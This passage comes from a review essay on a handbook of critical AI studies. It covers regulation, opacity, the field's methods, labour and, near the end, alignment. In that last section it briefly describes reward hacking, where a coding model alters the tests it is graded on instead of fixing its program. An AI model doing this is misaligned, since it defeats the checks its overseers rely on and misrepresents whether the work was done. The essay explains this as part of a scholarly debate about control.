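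The economist Catherine Tucker's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025) uses the same term differently, for cases where a system has too little data on a person to return any output, as may happen to someone with no credit history. Tucker wants regulators to treat this harm as seriously as bias and discrimination. If they did, many firms would probably comply by gathering more data on the people they had missed. Albert and Delano would first want to know whether those people wanted their data collected.

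Ana Pop Stefanija investigated the data that several digital technology companies held about her. In the passage Rudolph quotes, she reports that there are ways to obtain the information, but "almost no ways of knowing how that data might and will affect us", and no clear way to act on it afterwards. For instance, someone might learn that an advertising company has labelled her "likely to move house" without learning whether a landlord or lender ever saw the label.

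Pop Stefanija investigated only her own data, so her experience can't show how companies treat people in general. But most people have less time and knowledge than a researcher who studies algorithms, so they are unlikely to learn more than she did. She concludes that problems rooted in unequal power need systemic remedies. She argues that before an organisation uses AI for a decision, someone should ask whether AI should be used at all, and that people must be able to challenge and overturn its recommendations. A right to overturn them would require legislation, since companies have no reason to give up the final decision voluntarily.

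### Governance

The chapters on regulation contain both a case for better rules and several reasons to expect little from them. Lee, Orr and colleagues (2023), in *Barriers to Regulating AI*, describe a field with three kinds of fracture:

- **Definitions.** "AI" covers techniques and uses that have little in common, so legislators struggle to say what a law on AI applies to.
- **Interventions.** Companies, standards bodies and governments all issue their own rules, and many of these are voluntary. One survey that Lee and colleagues cite found 84 sets of ethics guidelines, with few from Africa, Central Asia or Central and South America.
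- **Outcomes.** Unclear rules end up before the courts, where a large company can afford years of litigation and treat a fine as a cost of business. The people whom its systems harm usually can't.

Industry also has more say while the rules are being written. Kajava and Sawhney examined some 300 responses to the EU's 2021 proposal for an AI law. Companies and business associations sent the most responses, and wrote mostly about the definition of AI and the burden of compliance. Universities and research institutes were more concerned with harm to individuals, human rights and democratic values.

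Two cases in Lee and colleagues' chapter concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In the first, a Swedish school tested face recognition on its pupils with their consent. It was fined on the ground that pupils depend too much on their school to consent freely, so the regulation did take account of power in this case. In the second, an Uber driver in the Netherlands complained that an algorithm had unfairly dismissed him. The court rejected his claim because a human had made the final decision, and the GDPR's protection covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". On this reading, an employer could escape the rule by having someone click "approve". The loophole has since proved narrower, because in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with several drivers and found the human involvement in their dismissals little more than symbolic.

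Lee and colleagues think that uniform AI rules for Europe are "unrealistic" and sometimes undesirable, because AI harms different groups in different ways. They follow the information scholar Steven Jackson, who argues that people learn how a system works by studying where it breaks and who repairs it. On this view, fractures in the regulation would be places where affected communities could press for changes.

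This advice is hard to reconcile with their own evidence. They write that large technology companies "materially benefit from fragmentation" because it lets them present self-regulation as the practical choice, so embracing the fractures would suit those companies. Lee and colleagues partly answer this objection by keeping the principles that most guidelines share as a possible basis for binding law. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also shows that a legislature can apply one framework across all sectors while setting different duties for different levels of risk.

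Manuel Carabantes is more pessimistic. Drawing on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, he gives three reasons why AI systems are opaque. Developers choose methods that perform well even when nobody can understand how they work, companies and governments keep the systems secret with the help of the law, and most people lack the training to understand them. In Rudolph's summary, Carabantes holds that this opacity mainly serves those who use AI for surveillance, influence and profit, and expects more surveillance and manipulation.

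In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson and six co-authors (2022) use the same three forms of opacity for a more hopeful purpose. They argue that policymakers have relied on too narrow an idea of "explainability" and propose ways to broaden it. Burrell's scheme is therefore compatible with both reform and pessimism, but it does show where a reformer could start. Lawmakers cannot make a neural network simple, but they created the trade-secret protection that hides it and could limit that protection. Pop Stefanija's experience suggests that disclosure alone would not be enough, because she got past some of the secrecy and still could not tell how the data would affect her.

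Carl Öhman, a political scientist at Uppsala University according to TIME's *Carl Öhman* page, makes a harsher charge in chapter 38, subtitled "When data protection is turned against the working class". For example, this could happen if a union suspected a delivery company's software of giving its members the worst shifts. The union would need everyone's shift records to prove it, and the company could refuse by arguing that the records are workers' personal data. An individual right would then weaken workers who can only win collectively. If that is the problem, better enforcement of the existing law would make it worse, and the remedy would be a collective right to see the data.

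### Whether machines act

Kajava and Sawhney provide the most systematic evidence on how officials write about AI. They collected all 20 reports that AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service, published in 2020 and 2021, nearly 1,300 pages in total. They then used software that analyses grammar to find sentences in which "AI" is the subject of an active verb. The verbs included "help", "create", "protect" and "threaten". One report describes AI as having helped to fight COVID-19, although people had done so by using or paying for AI systems. The reports also often present the adoption of AI as a race and AI itself as a force. Both metaphors favour haste, the first by implying that those who stop to deliberate will lose, and the second by implying that AI is beyond the reach of a vote.

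The search is stronger evidence of a habit of speech than of a mistake in anyone's thinking. People also write that vaccines save lives, and no reader thinks vaccines have intentions. To show that the habit matters, researchers would have to test whether people who read such sentences about AI hold companies less responsible for what their systems do.

Lindgren's 2020 agenda put human and technological actors on equal terms. Bloom goes further by calling for "trans-human solidarity", a common struggle of people and machines against exploitation. It is hard to see what a machine would be struggling for. Bloom's practical proposals don't depend on the idea, because organisers can use a chatbot without considering it a participant in their struggle.

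The Uber case shows that the choice of words can have legal consequences. To get the GDPR's protection, the driver had to argue that software had dismissed him, and the company could win by pointing to a human employee. Kajava and Sawhney would prefer to say that Uber used software to dismiss him. This description is better, but it would not have helped him in court, because his claim under the GDPR depended on how much of the decision the machine had made.

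## Reception, gaps and place in the field

Rudolph's review appeared in April 2024 in the *Journal of Applied Learning & Teaching*. He recommends the Handbook "highly and unreservedly" and calls Lindgren's introduction excellent, but he has reservations.

Generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, has little presence in the book. The index lists ChatGPT once. OpenAI released ChatGPT only a year before the Handbook came out, so many contributors had probably drafted their chapters by then. The gap is slightly smaller than it looks from the index, because Kajava and Sawhney discuss GPT-4 and other language models by name and warn that people will credit these models with intelligence and even sentience.

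Rudolph is more troubled by the absence of China. He partly excuses the shortage of other non-Western authors because he assumes critical theory on AI is hard to obtain from those countries, and he points to Okolo's chapter, which shows how far Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia trail in AI publications. China is "an AI superpower", yet no contributor works there and the index lists only one page on it, in the chapter on AI imaginaries by Vanessa Richter and two colleagues. The index may be incomplete, since Arun Teja Polcumpally's chapter is about AI and geopolitics. Even so, the neglect of China is a serious weakness in a book about power. Many chapters are about private companies that resist regulation, and their conclusions may not hold where the state has much more control over companies.

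Rudolph also finds the prose hard for readers without a background in critical theory, sociology or philosophy. He mostly defends it, arguing that difficult ideas need difficult language, but admits that some passages are more complicated than necessary. The difficulty matters more than he acknowledges, because Elgar also aims the book at developers and policymakers. His complaint about the price is much weaker now that the paperback has come out at about a fifth of the hardback's price.

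The endorsements on Akademika's page are weaker evidence than a review, because publishers ask for endorsements and print only favourable ones. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls the book a "welcome antidote" to technological optimism. The media theorist Christian Fuchs calls it "excellent reading", but he sits on the editorial board of Lindgren's journal. Rudolph's closing paragraph makes nearly the same points as Coeckelbergh's endorsement, in nearly the same order, so the two are best treated as one judgement.

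### Earlier collections and later citations

Several shorter collections had already covered much of the same ground. In *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), a nine-chapter collection subtitled "An Incursion into Critical AI Studies", Roberge and Castelle asked whether attempts to make machine learning fair are "doomed to cooptation and failure". *Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data* summarises one of their objections to calls for fair and accountable AI, which usually assume that something "upstream", such as skewed data, causes harm "downstream". Roberge and Castelle think this way of explaining harm tends to support a positivist project, one that treats society as a set of measurable causes and effects. For example, a researcher might trace a refused loan to bad data without asking why the bank wanted the model.

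Verdegem's *AI for Everyone?* (2021) anticipated Lindgren's programme most closely. In it, Verdegem wrote that power "must be at the centre of our conversations about AI" and that AI ethics, though valuable, has serious limits as a way to bring about change. He and three of his contributors, Wolfgang Hofkirchner, James Steinhoff and Benedetta Brevini, also wrote for the Handbook. His collection is free to read online. It has only fifteen chapters, but one, by Lina Dencik, covers what trade unions could do about AI, a subject that none of the Handbook's chapter titles mentions.

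Hanemaayer (2022) edited *Artificial Intelligence and Its Discontents*, which began with papers that did not fit into a journal's special issue. In an interview of the same title with CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, she says that critics inside and outside AI development form a distinct field that "merits its own unification". Her book covers automated justice in China and COVID-19 apps in India, so work of this kind was available before 2023.

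Five months before the Handbook came out, Raley and Rhee's *Critical AI* (2023) introduced a special issue of the journal *American Literature* on what they called "a field in formation". They expect more technical skill of critics than Lindgren does. One of their models is the artist Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips over three months in the Netherlands, labelled each by hand, and used the pictures to train an image generator. Someone who has done this knows how many small judgements go into a data set, such as whether a flower is "dead" or still "blooming".

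The Handbook therefore did not give the field its name, and it was not the first book to focus on power. Its main contribution is its range. It has several times as many chapters as any of these collections.

Later authors have cited the Handbook as a landmark of the field. *(Un)Stable Diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) lists it alongside work by Raley and Rhee and by Roberge and Castelle as representative of critical AI studies. Two of the paper's four authors wrote the Handbook's second chapter, and Lindgren is editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, so the citation is not independent. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025), whose authors have no such connection, cites the book as a whole and also uses individual chapters, including Ballatore and Natale's on the myth of AI.

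In both articles, "Lindgren 2023" refers to the Handbook, as their reference lists confirm. The citation needs checking each time because some scholars date Lindgren's *Critical Theory of AI* to 2023 as well. Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren himself cite that book as "2023a" and the Handbook as "2023b".

Elgar has since published the *Handbook on Anthropology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with an introduction by Sahana Udupa and Peter Hervik. Three of its chapter titles mention China and several concern generative AI, so it fills two of the gaps Rudolph noticed.

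### The lack of a shared method

Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), who work in the field themselves, say in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that critical AI researchers have imported methods from their home disciplines and developed none in common. They say many have fallen into "humanities red teaming", named after the practice of hiring people to attack a system and expose its faults. A critic types in a prompt, gets a bad answer, and treats it as evidence against the whole system. For example, critics built arguments on the fact that image generators drew hands with too many fingers, and those arguments had little support once developers fixed the fault.

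Such evidence is weak even while the fault lasts, because a generative model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a model gets a certain question wrong one time in twenty, a critic who asks it twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer to quote (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Readers can't tell from that quotation whether the model is wrong one time in twenty or half the time.

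Offert and Dhaliwal also object to calling AI a "black box". The term suggests that critics can study only inputs and outputs, and it suits companies that want their products to seem mysterious. But developers build each model from earlier designs, and often from parts of earlier models, so a researcher can learn a good deal from its history.

These objections affect some of the Handbook's chapters more than others. Kajava and Sawhney's policy reports and the court cases in the chapter by Lee and colleagues remain good evidence however much the models improve, but Chiodo's description of AI as inscrutable is more vulnerable to them.

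A possible reply comes from Raley and Rhee, who say that the field's concepts "must remain unsettled" because the technology keeps changing. That is reasonable for concepts, but researchers can disagree about what power is and still agree that one bad answer is weak evidence about a model.

### What 300 articles are about

Ericson and colleagues tried to describe the field by counting words. The 300 articles left from their 1,212 Scopus records contain about 2.6 million words. A program called doc2vec turned each article into a list of 300 numbers, so that articles with similar language got similar lists. A second procedure sorted the articles into six clusters. The team tried other numbers of clusters and chose six because the resulting map was easy to read. Articles near a border can change clusters when the procedure runs again.

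Two of the clusters are mostly about gender, and two are closer to mainstream AI ethics, with words such as "bias" and "fairness". The remaining two, with 95 articles between them, centre on capital and labour and on surveillance and power. The team compared these 95 with the other 205 by counting how often certain words occur in an average article:

| Word or part of a word | In the 95 articles | In the other 205 |
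|---|---|---|
| capitalis- | 16.05 | 3.71 |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |
| patriarch- | 0.55 | 1.24 |

Ericson and colleagues conclude that the field is divided. Ideas about gender, race and colonialism have spread through it and into more mainstream AI research, while Marxist work has remained largely separate. They suspect that scholars of capitalism avoid the word "bias" because it makes injustice sound like a technical fault. They also see a risk that when researchers add a critical perspective to a project for improving AI, the project's other aims will displace it, and that Marxists will develop their theories without enough evidence.

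The method exaggerates the rift. The software grouped the articles by vocabulary, so the groups were bound to differ in vocabulary, as the team acknowledges. The search terms also determined part of the result, since they included "capitalis-" but not "labour", "worker" or "trade union". The team excluded books, although critical scholars publish much of their best-known work as books, such as Crawford's *Atlas of AI*. The team also mistakenly writes that "patriarch-" is more common in the 95 articles, when the table shows the opposite. None of this rules out a real divide, but the figures are poor evidence of its size.

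The Handbook has a similar divide, with political economy and discrimination in separate parts. Brown's chapter on virtual assistants is an exception, because she connects race and gender with the history of labour.

### Arguments from hype and arguments from power

Critics of AI often combine arguments that it works less well than its sellers claim with arguments about who owns it and who decides how to use it. Progress since 2023 has undermined many of the arguments about how well AI works, but it may strengthen those about ownership and control.

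Ericson and colleagues write that marketing hides the "poor functioning" of generative AI and that a few mostly American companies control its development. Only the first claim has since become harder to defend.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also combine the two in their analysis of 31 public texts on AI, most from the year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that commentators exaggerate how well AI can generalise or produce anything new. They also argue that calls for urgent action leave too little time for democratic debate and hand decisions to experts and AI companies. Faster progress weakens the first argument but makes the second more important, because governments will feel more pressure to act quickly.

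The clearest test concerns labour. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measured how often the agents' work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Agents have improved quickly since then, so that score is now weaker evidence of hype than it was at the time. Bassett and Roberts are right that people have had the same argument about automation since the 1950s, but this progress makes it harder to dismiss the present fear as a revival of the old one.

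Steinhoff's argument that employers use AI to replace expensive workers looks stronger than it did in 2023. Suppose an agent does a $500 design job for $20. The client and the AI company share the $480 saving, and the designer loses her fee. Their shares depend on how many companies sell such agents, which is a question of political economy. The index measures projects, not jobs or wages, so it cannot show how many designers will lose work.

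### Alignment and the question of control

None of the 76 chapter titles in Akademika's list mentions alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or existential risk (the danger that AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). Eleonore Fournier-Tombs's chapter has "safe" in its title, but it is about women's rights and AI inside the United Nations. Sukanto Bhattacharya asks how close AI is to human intelligence and proposes moral reasoning as a measure. Other authors may discuss alignment or existential risk, but nobody made either a main subject.

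In 2021, Verdegem explained why he preferred to study the narrow AI systems that already affected people's lives. Experts disagreed about whether AI with general abilities was possible, and many of those who thought it was did not expect it soon. His priority was sensible at the time, but it is less so now that a single model can write software, translate documents and analyse data.

McKelvey and colleagues are more dismissive. They treat much of the alarm that followed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments as "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that adopts the industry's exaggerated claims. This is a fair complaint about some newspaper coverage, but a warning can help a company's marketing and still be correct, so critics have to examine the evidence for it.

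Some of that evidence bears on the dispute over whether machines act. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a grader scores a model's attempts and the model changes to score higher. Some models learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

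Kajava and Sawhney could accept this without attributing a will to the model. In Searle's terms, altering the tests is behaviour, and people designed the training that produced it. But researchers who avoid all talk of what a model pursues will struggle to describe what went wrong or to predict what the model will do next. Similarly, a dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone, but she still needs to know what it tends to go after. Reward hacking also does not support Lindgren and Holmström's idea of humans and machines as actors "on equal terms", because a system can pursue a goal without being equal to a person.

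A safety researcher would object that the Handbook mostly treats AI as an instrument of the companies and states that own it, and so assumes that they can control it. If they can't, changing who owns it is not enough. A workers' cooperative that trained a model in the same way might also get one that scores well in training without doing the intended task.

A critical scholar would reply that loss of control has social causes. Companies decide how fast to build and how much to test, and competition pushes them to hurry. She would also ask whose intentions a model should follow. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly might count as aligned even if the owner were an employer who used it to watch every worker all day.

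The reply is right about who makes the decisions, but it does not answer the technical objection. Public ownership or strict regulation would give citizens more say over what a model is for, but someone would still have to find out whether the model does what they decided.
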